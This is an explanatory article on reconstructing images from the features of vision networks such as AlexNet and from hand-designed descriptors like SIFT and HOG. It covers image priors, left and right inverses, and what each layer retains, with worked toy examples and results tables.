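# Reconstructing images from the features of vision networks, and what it showed about what networks retain

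## Features, invariance and what inverting a network means

Feature inversion is the recovery of an image, exactly or roughly, from the numbers that a neural network computes while processing it. A network trained to name the objects in photographs turns the pixels into a list of numbers, then turns that list into another, layer by layer, until it has one score for each kind of object. From 2014, researchers reconstructed images from the lists in the middle and at the end of this chain to learn what each layer keeps of an image and what it discards. This can't be seen by looking at the numbers, because they result from training rather than an engineer's design. Nobody can tell from reading a list of 4,096 values whether it still contains the colour of a car or the position of a dog.

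Because the results are pictures, they are easy to misread. Any method that turns a network's numbers back into a picture needs some assumption about what pictures look like. If a reconstruction has a green lawn in it, the green may come from the network's numbers or from the method's assumption that lawns are usually green. The main question in this line of work is how much comes from each.

### From pixels to class scores in AlexNet

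Much of the early work inverted AlexNet, the network with which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoff Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The contest supplied about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes (school bus, soup bowl, bell pepper), and entrants' programs had to classify photographs they had not seen. The right class was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the network as five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones.

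An image enters as 227 × 227 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 154,587 numbers. (The paper gives the width as 224. The course notes in Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* point out that this cannot be right without some unmentioned padding, because the first layer's filters do not fit that width a whole number of times.)

The first layer of AlexNet is a convolution. A filter is a small block of weights, 11 × 11 pixels by 3 colours, or 363 weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it, and adds up the products and a constant. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, for instance an edge at a certain angle. The filter then moves four pixels along, and the network repeats the calculation with the same weights. An image 227 pixels wide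 and high has (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions across and 55 down. AlexNet has 96 of these filters, so the first convolution yields 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 numbers.

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative number with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Both −2 and −50 become 0, so later layers receive the same value for either one.

Max-pooling then shrinks the grid. AlexNet keeps only the largest number in each 3 × 3 window, with windows spaced two apart. This discards the maximum's exact position in the window, which is why Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, call max-pooling non-invertible. Their technique for projecting a network's activity back into pixels uses "switches", which record the position of each maximum as the image passes through the network. The pooled features do not contain this information, so the technique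 does not invert the features alone.

Each later convolutional layer works the same way on the output of the layer before it. Pooling follows the first, second and fifth convolutional layers, and the first two also have a step that rescales each number according to nearby responses. After the last pooling step, the image is a 6 × 6 grid with 256 numbers at each position, or 9,216 in all.

In the first fully connected layer, each of the 4,096 outputs is a weighted sum of all 9,216 inputs, with its own set of weights, so the order of the outputs no longer corresponds to positions in the image. The second layer also has 4,096 outputs, and the last has 1,000. These are the logits, the raw scores for the 1,000 classes. The network converts them to probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit of class i. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves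 the probabilities unchanged, so the softmax removes that constant, but it removes no other information.

| Stage | Shape | Count of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Input pixels | 227 × 227 × 3 | 154,587 |
| First convolution | 55 × 55 × 96 | 290,400 |
| First pooling | 27 × 27 × 96 | 69,984 |
| Second convolution | 27 × 27 × 256 | 186,624 |
| Second pooling | 13 × 13 × 256 | 43,264 |
| Third and fourth convolutions | 13 × 13 × 384 | 64,896 each |
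| Fifth convolution | 13 × 13 × 256 | 43,264 |
| Last pooling | 6 × 6 × 256 | 9,216 |
| First and second fully connected layers | 4,096 | 4,096 each |
| Last fully connected layer (logits) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The eight layers are usually called CONV1 to CONV5 and FC6 to FC8, but papers differ on where a layer ends. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) counts the ReLU and the pooling as part of the layer before them, so its CONV5 is the list of 9,216 numbers. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) lists every step separately, for a total of twenty. Both papers use a close copy of AlexNet from the Caffe software library.

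### What a layer keeps

The features of an image x, also called its representation and written Φ(x), are the numbers that the network computes for x at a chosen layer. Every layer has its own Φ. A pre-image of a set of features is any input that produces those features, and there may be many.

A toy case with two pixels shows why. The input is a pair (a, b), and the layer is a single max-pooling step, Φ(a, b) = max(a, b). Suppose the feature is 3. Its pre-images are the infinitely many pairs in which one number is 3 and the other is no larger, such as (3, 1), (1, 3), (3, 3) and (3, −100). Suppose also that real photographs are rare among all possible pairs, as they are among all possible grids of pixels, and that only two of these pre-images, (3, 1) and (1, 3), occur as photographs, equally often.

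An invariance is a change to the input that leaves the features the same, or nearly so. The toy feature is invariant to swapping the two pixels, and to any change in the smaller one that doesn't make it exceed the larger. Some invariance is useful in a classifier, since a dog is still a dog if it moves slightly to the left. Zeiler and Fergus measured invariance in a network much like AlexNet. They shifted, enlarged and rotated five images by increasing amounts and compared the features before and after. Small changes altered the first layer's features drastically, but affected those at layer 7 much less. The final output was stable under shifts and enlargements, but generally not under rotation.

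Invariance and loss of information are the same thing. If Φ is exactly invariant to lighting, the features no longer contain information about the lighting. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) therefore set out to describe this loss by studying all the images that share one representation.

Experiments are needed to find out how much information AlexNet loses, because its architecture alone does not determine this. Picking one class out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits, so training does not directly reward keeping any other information through to the output. But the 1,000 logits can hold far more than ten bits, so they could still contain information about colour, position and texture.

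In any network, a layer cannot add information about the input image, a limit known as the data processing inequality. The first convolution turns 154,587 pixel values into 290,400 numbers, but these hold no more information about the image than the pixels did. If two photographs have identical features at FC6, they also have identical features at FC7 and identical logits. The inequality limits only the amount of information, so later layers can still make what remains much easier to use. For example, the pixels already contain the class of the object, but nobody can compute it from them with a simple formula.

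The inequality also means that a reconstruction computed from the features can hold no more information about that particular photograph than the features do. Any extra detail comes from an image prior, an assumption about what natural images look like. A prior may be a rule written by hand, such as "neighbouring pixels usually have similar values", or something that a second network learns from a million photographs.

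### Two inverses

*Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) distinguishes two meanings of "inverse". Let φ stand for a given set of features.

- A right inverse returns an image whose features match the target: Φ(Φ⁻¹(φ)) ≈ φ.
- A left inverse returns the original image: Φ⁻¹(Φ(x)) ≈ x.

If every image had its own features, one function could be both a left inverse, which recovers the original image from its features, and a right inverse, which returns an image with the given features. When several images share the same features, an exact right inverse still exists because it can return any of them, but an exact left inverse does not. In the toy case, a left inverse would have to return (3, 1) for one photograph and (1, 3) for the other, even though its input is the number 3 both times.

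The feature-matching search of 2014, which adjusts an image's pixels until its features match the target, approximates the right inverse. In the toy case, it would minimize (max(a, b) − 3)² from random starting values. Suppose it starts at (0, −100). Only the larger number affects the maximum, so the search raises a to 3, leaves b at −100, and stops with a perfect match. The −100 is left over from the starting point, and nothing in the feature could have removed it. Something very similar happens in a real network. When Mahendran and Vedaldi made their image prior much weaker, the search still matched the features very accurately, but the images barely resembled natural ones.

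With a hand-written prior, such as a small penalty on a² + b², the toy search ends close to (3, 0). That point is much nearer to a photograph than (3, −100), but it is still not a photograph.

The trained decoder of 2015 is a second network that learns from many pairs of features and images to output the image, and it approximates the left inverse. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained theirs to make the squared difference in pixels as small as possible on average. For the toy case this error is easy to work out. If the decoder answers (p, q) whenever the feature is 3, its expected squared error is

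½[(p − 3)² + (q − 1)²] + ½[(p − 1)² + (q − 3)²] = (p − 2)² + (q − 2)² + 2.

The smallest possible expected error is 2, at (2, 2). Always returning the same one of the two real photographs gives an expected error of 4, because the error is 0 when the guess is right and 8 when it is wrong. So the best decoder by this standard returns (2, 2), which is the average of the two photographs but not a photograph itself. It is not a pre-image either, since its feature is 2 instead of 3.

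In general, the reconstruction with the lowest expected squared error is the expected pre-image, the average of all natural images that could have produced the given features, weighted by how likely each image is. If those images agree on the colour of the sky but have the edge of a roof in slightly different places, their average keeps the sky's colour but blurs the edge of the roof. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore take the amount of blur as a sign of how invariant the features are.

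### Two errors

Each inverse has its own measure of success. For the right inverse it is the feature-space error, the distance between the features of the reconstruction x* and those of the original x:

‖Φ(x*) − Φ(x)‖ / N_Φ.

Mahendran and Vedaldi set N_Φ to the average distance between the features of two images in their test set of 100. Some such scaling is necessary because a distance of 0.1 is very large in a layer where the features of all images lie close together, and negligible in one where they are spread widely.

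For the left inverse, the measure is the image-space error, ‖x* − x‖ / N, where N is the average pixel-space distance between two test images. Choosing another test image at random as the reconstruction would give an error of 100% on average.

Without the scaling, the candidates from the toy case compare as follows when the feature is 3:

| Answer | Its feature | Distance in feature space | Expected squared error in pixels | A photograph? |
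|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −100) | 3 | 0 | 10,407 | no |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 7 | no |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 0 | 4 | yes |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 1 | 2 | no |

The feature-space error does not distinguish between the first three answers, and the image-space error ranks the only photograph second. Dosovitskiy and Brox warn about image-space error with a picture of black and white stripes. A plain grey image has half the error of the same stripes shifted by one stripe's width, though most people would call the shifted stripes the better reconstruction. The pairs (3, 1) and (1, 3) correspond to the two positions of the stripes, and (2, 2) corresponds to the grey image.

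Even a perfect prior would not remove this difficulty. A method that had one, and returned only real photographs with matching features, would still answer either (3, 1) or (1, 3). The picture would be sharp and its feature exactly right, but half the time it would be the wrong picture. To tell which pixel was brighter, the method would need a switch of the kind Zeiler and Fergus recorded, which the feature does not include.

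## Before 2014: images recovered from hand-designed descriptors

Researchers were inverting neural networks a quarter of a century before AlexNet. They used backpropagation, the calculation by which a network learns. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would change that error. Carried one step further, the same calculation gives the effect of a small change in each input value. Inversion keeps the weights fixed and changes the input x instead. For a network f and a target output y, it repeats the step

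x ← x − η ∂E/∂x, where E = ½‖f(x) − y‖²,

with a small step size η, until the output is close to y.

The earliest known example of network inversion dates from 1986, when Ronald Williams trained a network on NETtalk, a collection of English words and their pronunciations, and ran the errors back to its input layer. Linden (1992) recounted this in *Re: Network Inversion*, a newsgroup post on the history of the method. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, arrived at the method independently and proposed it as a way to examine networks and test their reliability. One use was to generate counterexamples, inputs very close to the boundary between two classes, which a person could label correctly and add to the training data. Engineers also used inversion for control. They took a network that predicted the result of an action and searched for the action that would bring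 a system closest to its goal, such as keeping a pole balanced on a cart.

The inputs found depended on where the search began. In *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999) therefore called them "random inversions" and added explicit conditions, such as requiring the input nearest to a chosen reference point. But the early methods had no image prior, as Mahendran and Vedaldi note, so they could easily have produced noise when applied to a photograph.

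Computer vision before 2012 relied mostly on descriptors, features that engineers designed by hand. Descriptors are a good test of inversion because researchers knew from the formula what information each one removed. If a reconstruction contained that information anyway, the image prior had supplied it.

### What the descriptors discard

SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) describes a small patch of an image by the directions of its edges. At each pixel it computes the gradient, which is the direction and strength of the change in brightness. It divides the patch into a 4 × 4 grid of cells and adds up the gradient strength in each cell for each of eight directions, giving 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. It then scales this vector to a fixed length and caps large values. SIFT discards absolute brightness, because adding 50 to every pixel leaves the gradients unchanged. It also discards absolute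 contrast, because doubling every pixel doubles the gradients and the scaling cancels this. It does not use colour, and the sums blur the exact position of an edge within its cell.

HOG (histogram of oriented gradients) computes similar sums over a grid of cells covering a whole window, and scales each cell's numbers relative to those of neighbouring cells. An edge can move by up to the width of a cell without changing the descriptor much.

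Local binary descriptors such as BRIEF and FREAK are simpler still. They average the brightness around two points in a patch, subtract one average from the other, and keep only the sign. Repeating this for 256 pairs of points reduces a 32 × 32 pixel patch from 1,024 bytes to 32. BRIEF picks its points at random, while FREAK uses a retina-like pattern, with the finest measurements in the centre.

### Rebuilding photographs from patches

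In 2011 Weinzaepfel, Jégou and Pérez rebuilt whole photographs from SIFT descriptors in *Reconstructing an image from its local descriptors*. They were concerned about privacy because copyright holders looking for illegal copies might send an outside search company descriptors instead of the images, assuming nobody could interpret them.

Standard software finds "interest regions" in an image and lists each one's position, size, shape and orientation along with its SIFT descriptor. For each region, Weinzaepfel and colleagues searched a database of about 6.8 million descriptors from 1,491 holiday photographs for the most similar descriptor, took the patch of photograph it came from, and stretched it to fit. They pasted the largest patches first and the smaller, more reliable ones on top, and adjusted the colours at the seams. They filled areas without regions, such as clear sky, by smooth interpolation.

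Famous monuments were easy to recognize in the reconstructions, even when the database contained no picture of the same scene. Buildings and text came out better than plants or people. A viewer could find the cars in one picture but not tell their make. Images with fewer than 100 regions generally came out badly.

The database supplied the colour in the reconstructions. When Weinzaepfel and colleagues reconstructed a black-and-white photograph, the result was in colour, and the main colour changed when they used a different database. The overall layout came from the input's list of positions and shapes, not from the 128 numbers in each descriptor.

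d'Angelo, Jacques and colleagues (2012), in *From Bits to Images*, objected that looking up patches reveals little about the information in a descriptor. It mostly confirms that SIFT is good at finding similar patches, which was already known. They worked with binary descriptors and used no image database at all. Their method knows which pairs of points the descriptor compares, and starts from a blank patch. It then repeats three steps:

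1. Compute the signs for the current patch, and adjust the patch to correct those that disagree with the descriptor.
2. Write the patch as a sum of wavelets, simple light-and-dark patterns of various sizes, and keep only the largest 40% of the coefficients.
3. Reset the average brightness to mid-grey, since the descriptor does not contain it.

The second step is the image prior, which assumes only that a few simple patterns can make up most of a patch. This prior is far weaker than a library of real photographs.

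The method recovered the main edge direction of each patch from 512 bits. Patches laid side by side looked very little like the original, but when they overlapped, the edges joined into clear outlines. BRIEF gave broad, blurred edges and FREAK gave small, sharp ones at the centre of each patch, as their patterns of points would suggest. In a photograph of book covers reconstructed from FREAK descriptors, a reader could make out three of four titles. The wavelet assumption does not favour letters, so the readable text is good evidence that the information came from the descriptors and their positions.

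### HOGgles and the false alarms

HOG was the usual descriptor for object detectors, which slide a window over a photograph and score each position for an object such as a car. These detectors made strange mistakes, such as finding a car in sea water. In *HOGgles* (2013), Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues reconstructed images from HOG descriptors to find out why.

They first tried to adjust pixels until the HOG features matched, but the results were poor, probably because HOG is very sensitive to noise and the search got stuck. (Mahendran and Vedaldi made this kind of search work a year later, with much lower feature-space error than HOGgles.) Their best method used a paired dictionary, about 1,000 small image patterns, each with a matching HOG pattern. They learned the pairs from about a million patches, so that the same weights would rebuild both a patch and its descriptor. To invert a descriptor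 y, the method finds weights α that

minimize ‖Vα − y‖², subject to ‖α‖₁ ≤ λ,

where the columns of V are the HOG patterns. The limit λ on the total size of the weights sets most of them to zero. The reconstruction is Uα, the same mixture of the image patterns in U. If 0.7 of one HOG pattern and 0.3 of another reproduce the descriptor, the picture is 0.7 and 0.3 of their partners.

Vondrick and colleagues compared this with three simpler methods. The first averaged the database patches that scored highest on a detector built from the descriptor. The second, ridge regression, used a linear formula fitted to many pairs of descriptors and images. It returned a blur because it averages over the small shifts that HOG ignores. The third searched combinations of basic image patterns for an image whose descriptor matched. For the human test, they showed people 2,000 windows, either as reconstructions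 or as HOG glyphs, the standard diagrams of short strokes. They asked which of 20 kinds of object each window contained, so guessing would score 5%.

| Method | Correlation with the original pixels | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average of database patches | 0.671 | 28.2% |
| Ridge regression | 0.656 | 25.8% |
| Search among basic patterns | 0.620 | 35.5% |
| Paired dictionary | 0.637 | 38.3% |
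| HOG glyph | – | 19.1% |

The two methods that produced the blurriest images came closest to the original pixels, but people recognized fewer objects in those images than in the sharper ones. This is the same conflict as with the striped image and the grey one.

HOG doesn't explicitly encode colour either. When Vondrick and colleagues trained the dictionary on colour images, it learned which colours usually go with the edges of grass. It often coloured grass and sky correctly but gave arbitrary colours to indoor scenes and manufactured objects.

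The reconstructions could also reveal details that a person would miss in the original photograph. One photograph shows a man standing in a dark room. The image recovered from its HOG features also shows a wall, a lamp post and a chair behind him, because HOG's local scaling amplifies faint edges.

Vondrick and colleagues then reconstructed images from the HOG features of windows that a leading detector had misclassified. The reconstructions looked like people, chairs and cars, although the original photographs showed things like cherries and buses. The researchers concluded that HOG itself caused these errors, and that more training data or a better learning algorithm was unlikely to remove them.

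Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, tested this by having people perform the same task as the detector. For each category, 25 people judged each of about 5,000 reconstructed windows, about a fifth of which contained the object. They did about as well as the detector on cars, slightly better on chairs and slightly worse on people. They were nearly perfect when shown the original photographs of the chair windows.

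HOG may not account for all of the large gap between the two chair results. People saw the dictionary's pictures rather than the descriptors, and the dictionary loses some detail. A much slower method, which built up an image from triangles over several days, recovered finer detail from the same kind of descriptor. The dictionary could also have made an ambiguous patch look more like a familiar object than the descriptor required. The experiment therefore supports the claim that HOG discards useful information, but it doesn't show how many of the false alarms were unavoidable.

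The 2015 paper also produced several reconstructions from one descriptor, by penalizing each new picture for resembling the earlier ones. In the reconstructions of a photograph of a man, his head and the background edges shifted slightly from one picture to the next. Comparing the pictures shows directly that HOG tolerates small shifts, whereas a single reconstruction would show only one of the possible positions.

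### Bags of visual words

Large image-search systems often replaced each descriptor with the nearest entry in a fixed list of typical ones, called visual words, and stored only how many times each word occurred. These counts, known as a bag of visual words, don't include the descriptors' positions in the image, so the patch-stitching method of 2011 cannot use them.

Kato and Harada (2015), in *Image Reconstruction from Bag-of-Visual-Words*, an extended version of work from 2014, treated the missing layout as a jigsaw puzzle. The count specifies the pieces, and the task is to put them back on a grid. Even a 5 × 5 grid has 25!, or about 1.6 × 10²⁵, possible arrangements. Kato and Harada scored an arrangement with two costs:

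E = (1 − λ) E_adjacency + λ E_position.

The first is low when neighboring words often occur next to each other in a database of other photographs. The second is low when each word is where it usually occurs, such as sky near the top. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, balances the two. Their program kept 100 candidate arrangements, combined pairs of them, and improved each one by swapping pieces. It then turned the words back into patches and blended them. They tested it on 101 kinds of objects.

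Shuffling the words doesn't change their counts, so the method receives the same input. If a reconstruction has sky at the top, the descriptor shows that the image contained sky-like patches, but their position comes from the database.

### Different images with nearly the same descriptors

These recognizable pictures suggest that descriptors keep much of an image. But in 2011, Tatu and colleagues found that they could make any two images nearly identical in descriptor space by adding specially constructed noise. (Mahendran and Vedaldi describe this as a result about SIFT, Vondrick and colleagues as one about HOG.) If a cat and a car can have almost the same descriptor, it seems hard to recover the cat from it.

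Mahendran and Vedaldi reply that the trick needs structured noise, made of fine and rapid changes in brightness, that is very unlikely to occur in a natural image. Both findings can then be true, because a descriptor has a huge number of pre-images, including very different ones, but the natural photographs among them may look much alike. In the two-pixel example, (3, −100) also had exactly the right feature but was not a photograph.

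The reply is convincing for ordinary photographs, but it depends on the image prior because the descriptor alone does not rule out the noisy images. It also does not hold if someone makes such an image on purpose.

### Tracing why a unit responds

In 2013, researchers began to make pictures from the inside of AlexNet and similar networks, but the first well-known methods did not address what the networks retain about an image. Zeiler and Fergus's DeconvNet starts from an actual image and one activation, a single number in one layer, and sets every other number in that layer to zero. It then works back through the layers towards the pixels. At each pooling step, it returns each value to the position that a "switch" recorded during the forward pass. It replaces negative values with zero, then applies the layer's filters in reverse, which spreads each value over the patch it came from. The resulting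 picture shows the parts of the image that caused the activation.

Zeiler and Fergus did this for the nine images that activated each unit they examined most strongly. Units in the second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, those in the third to textures such as mesh, and those in the fourth to objects and parts such as dog faces and birds' legs. The nine image patches for one unit in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but the DeconvNet pictures showed that the unit responded to the grass in the background. The pictures also showed that AlexNet's first filters, which moved four pixels at a time, caused false patterns in the second layer. Smaller filters that moved two pixels at a time removed these patterns and improved classification.

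In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan and colleagues used gradients to calculate how much a small change in each pixel would alter the score of a class. They drew the result as a saliency map, bright where the score was most sensitive. They also used gradients to search for an artificial image that represented a class, such as "dog", without starting from any photograph's features.

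"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" showed that DeconvNet is close to a gradient calculation. At a max-pooling step, the gradient flows back to the position of the largest value, which is the position that DeconvNet's switch records. The two methods differ only at the ReLU, where DeconvNet zeroes any negative values being passed backward, while the gradient is zero wherever the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass.

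Both calculations therefore use information from the layers in between. In AlexNet, the three pooling steps output 122,464 maxima, each with a switch that records which of nine positions held the maximum. Springenberg and colleagues pointed out in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) that the switches tie a DeconvNet picture to the particular input image. When they applied the method to a network without max-pooling, which has no switches, it no longer produced sharp, recognizable structure for the higher layers. The sharp outline of a dog's face in a DeconvNet picture may therefore come from the switches, even if the final features no longer contain it.

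## 2014: searching for an image that matches the features

In 2014 Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi, at the University of Oxford, applied network inversion to AlexNet. Their program starts from an image of random noise, computes its features at a chosen layer, and changes the pixels step by step until those features match the features of a photograph. The program has the target features and the network's weights, but not the photograph. The inversions of the 1980s and 1990s had worked in much the same way but without an image prior, and Mahendran and Vedaldi added two simple ones.

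### The objective and its two priors

Let Φ₀ be the features of the photograph. The search looks for the image x that minimizes

‖Φ(σx) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ_α R_α(x) + λ_V R_V(x).

The first term measures the mismatch between the two sets of features. Dividing by ‖Φ₀‖² puts every layer on the same scale, with 0 for a perfect match and values below 1 near the solution. The constant σ is the average length of a natural image, treated as one long list of pixel values. It lets the search use an x of length about 1 while the network still receives pixel values in the range its first layers are suited to.

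The second term, the α-norm, keeps pixel values from becoming extreme:

R_α(x) = Σᵢ |xᵢ|^α, with α = 6,

where xᵢ is a pixel's difference from the mean. Doubling that difference multiplies the penalty by 64, so the term hardly affects moderate values but quickly stops large ones. The features cannot always do this job. In a network with normalization steps, as Mahendran and Vedaldi explain in their 2016 follow-up, rescaling the whole image has no effect on the output.

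The third term is total variation, which penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels:

R_V(x) = Σᵢⱼ [(x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²]^{β/2}.

For a colour image, the search computes this penalty separately for the red, green and blue values and adds the results. The exponent β determines how heavily sudden changes are penalised relative to gradual ones. Suppose that the brightness along a row of pixels has to rise from 0 to 10. The penalty is 10^β for a single jump and 5 × 2^β for five steps of 2. With β = 1, both penalties are 10. With β = 2, the penalty is 100 for the jump and 20 for the gradual rise.

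With β = 1, the reconstructions contained isolated "spikes" at the points where the network's coarse grid of filters and pooling windows samples the image. The penalty for a patch that differs in brightness from a flat background is roughly the difference times the length of the patch's border, so the way to get the right response at a sampled point with the least penalty is to change a tiny area by a large amount. Setting β = 2 removes the spikes by penalizing sudden jumps more heavily, but this also softens the edges of real objects, so the picture looks washed out. Exponents below 1 describe the edges in real photographs better but make the spikes worse. Mahendran and Vedaldi settled on β = 2, and later noted that at this value the term is a quadratic penalty on differences rather than total variation in the strict sense.

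To balance the terms, they suggest starting from

λ_α ≈ σ^α / (HW·B^α) and λ_V ≈ σ^β / (HW·(aB)^β),

where H and W are the height and width of the image, B is the normal limit of a pixel value (128 in most networks), and a is a small fraction such as 1%, the size of a typical difference between neighbours relative to B. With these weights, each prior comes to about 1 for an ordinary image, which is comparable to the mismatch. In the AlexNet experiments they kept λ_α at 2.16 × 10⁸ and tried λ_V at 0.5, 5 and 50.

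The search itself is gradient descent with momentum. At each step it computes the gradient ∇E of the whole objective with respect to the pixels, by backpropagation through the network, and then updates

μ ← 0.9μ − η∇E, x ← x + μ.

The vector μ is a running average of recent gradients, which helps keep small irregularities in the objective from stalling the search. After a few hundred steps, the program divides the step size η by ten and continues until the image settles. It then adds back the average ImageNet image, which AlexNet subtracts from every input. The objective has many local minima, so different starting noise leads to different results.

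Neither prior contains anything about objects, colours or layout. If a reconstruction shows a bird's neck, the smoothness penalty cannot have supplied it.

### A test on HOG and SIFT

Mahendran and Vedaldi first tried the method on two older hand-designed descriptors, HOG and SIFT. Vondrick and colleagues had already tried to match HOG features by adjusting an image, without much success. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute their better results to the prior and to exact gradients. To get those gradients, they rebuilt both descriptors as small convolutional networks with fixed filters. The networks' outputs were numerically indistinguishable from those of the standard software.

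The feature-space error on the first 100 images of the ImageNet validation set averaged 66.2% for HOGgles and 28.1% for the new search. HOGgles took two to three seconds per image and the search took 60 seconds on the same processor, though a graphics card made the search about ten times faster.

The comparison favours the search because it minimizes feature-space error, while HOGgles never computes the descriptor of the picture it produces. In the 2016 follow-up, Mahendran and Vedaldi used a variant of their search to draw the patterns that HOG-based object detectors look for, and compared the results with those from HOGgles. The search recovered finer detail, such as the wheel of a bicycle, but HOGgles drew stronger and straighter edges, for example on a car's roof. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that the straight edges may have come from HOGgles's prior, a dictionary of pieces of natural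 images.

A small change to HOG made it much easier to invert. HOG assigns each gradient entirely to one of 18 directions, whereas SIFT divides it between the two nearest. When Mahendran and Vedaldi gave HOG this softer binning, the error fell from 28.1% to 10.7%. Part of that improvement may come from an easier search. With hard binning, turning an edge slightly usually leaves it in the same bin, so the derivatives used in the search don't show which way to turn it.

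SIFT, computed on a dense grid of patches, had an error of 10.9%, about the same as the softer HOG, but its reconstructions were much more detailed. Mahendran and Vedaldi attributed this to HOG's heavier normalization, which discards more of the image. Two representations can therefore have similar errors in feature space but retain very different amounts of information about the image.

### AlexNet, layer by layer

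They then ran the search on every step of AlexNet, using the same 100 photographs, none of which were in the network's training data. The table gives the average feature-space error, in per cent, for the main steps. Bold figures mark the setting they chose for the pictures.

| Step | λ_V = 0.5 | λ_V = 5 | λ_V = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | **10.0** | 20.2 | 40.8 |
| First pooling | **21.9** | 30.3 | 54.1 |
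| Second convolution | **12.4** | 20.0 | 39.7 |
| Second pooling | 15.5 | **18.2** | 32.7 |
| Third convolution | 14.5 | **14.4** | 25.6 |
| Fourth convolution | 14.9 | **13.3** | 23.3 |
| Fifth convolution | 12.6 | 15.4 | **25.7** |
| Last pooling | 16.6 | 15.5 | **19.0** |
| FC6 | 12.4 | 14.2 | **18.6** |
| FC7 | 12.8 | 15.4 | **17.1** |
| FC8 (logits) | 5.3 | 5.9 | **8.5** |

AlexNet was not considerably harder to invert than HOG, although Mahendran and Vedaldi had expected it to be because it is much larger and deeper. The error rarely went above 20%.

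The reconstructions from the first few layers were nearly copies of the photograph. Those from all the convolutional layers still looked like the same photograph, but became fuzzier with depth. Those from the fully connected layers were compositions of parts similar but not identical to those in the original. For a photograph of a flamingo, the search from FC7 (after the ReLU) and from the logits returned several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes.

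Reconstructions from the logits still showed some identifiable visual elements of the original image. One test image was an abstract pattern that belongs to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its distinctive features appeared in the reconstructions from every layer. So the logits contain much more information than the image's class, even though the network was trained only to predict the correct class.

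The growing fuzziness is harder to interpret because the prior changes along with the layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the strength of the smoothness penalty, λ_V, partly by eye to get visually meaningful pictures, and made it 100 times as strong for the deep layers as for the first ones. It becomes ten times stronger just before the fifth convolution. At the fifth convolution, the features match to within 12.6% with the weak penalty but only 25.7% with the strong one, so some of the blur there must come from the prior.

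### Why the best match gave the least faithful picture

The logits have the lowest error in the table, but their reconstructions resemble the original least. They are computed from FC7, so they cannot hold more information about the image than FC7 does, even though their error is half as large.

The error measures how closely the search matched the target, and the 1,000 logits are easy to match because they set only 1,000 conditions on 154,587 pixel values. To a first approximation, this leaves at least 153,587 independent ways to change the pixels slightly without affecting the logits. At the first convolution, 290,400 numbers have to match, and almost any change to the image disturbs some of them. This leaves the search far less freedom, so the image it finds has to look like the photograph.

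The table supports this explanation. Raising λ_V from 0.5 to 50 quadruples the error at the first convolution, because smoothing removes detail that those features record. At FC7 the same change raises the error only from 12.8% to 17.1%, because those features are fairly insensitive to image smoothness.

Mahendran and Vedaldi defended measuring the error in feature space. They were looking for images that differ from the photograph but have the same features, since the differences show what the network ignores. A low image-space error was irrelevant to this aim. Dosovitskiy and Brox later measured the method's errors in pixels.

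A mismatch of 10% or 20% may not be small enough for two images to count as equivalent. The 2016 follow-up tested this by feeding the reconstructions back into the network. With a suitable prior strength, the network in most cases assigned more than 80% of them to the same class as the original photograph, including some very odd-looking ones. This is good evidence that the search usually finds images that are equivalent to the originals for classification.

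### Repeated searches

Running the search again from different noise gives another image with nearly the same features. The 2014 paper shows five reconstructions of one photograph from its 1,000 logits, all of which produce nearly the same logits. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared such sets across layers and found that features in deeper layers stayed nearly the same under larger deformations of the object.

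The differences between the pictures are informative only if all the pictures match the target about equally well. Otherwise the differences may just show where the search got stuck. In the follow-up, Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore ran 24 searches for each of 24 photographs. The errors for one photograph usually had a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less. They varied more with the strongest prior, which was used for the deepest layers, and there Mahendran and Vedaldi relied on the class test instead.

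Several reconstructions can show that a certain change to the image leaves a layer's features almost the same, but they are not a representative sample of all such changes. A local search stops at the first good solution it reaches, so the result depends strongly on the random start. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) lists this as a drawback of the method. If the flamingo is the same colour in all five reconstructions, the features may determine the colour, or five searches may have been too few to find another one.

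### Patches, channel groups and unexplained green

The search can also match only some of the features. Mahendran and Vedaldi matched only those at the central 5 × 5 positions of a convolutional layer's grid. The smoothness penalty then leaves the image flat wherever the pixels don't affect those features.

The filter sizes determine a feature's theoretical receptive field, the area of the image that can influence it. In the third convolutional layer this area is 99 pixels wide and neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart, so a 5 × 5 block of features can be influenced by a square 99 + 4 × 16 = 163 pixels wide. For the fifth layer, the square covers the whole image. In some layers the recovered content filled much less than this square. Pixels near the square's border affect the features through fewer chains of weights than pixels in the middle, so their effect is weaker. The size of the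 recovered content also depends on the prior, which blanks out any pixel whose effect is too small to outweigh the smoothness penalty.

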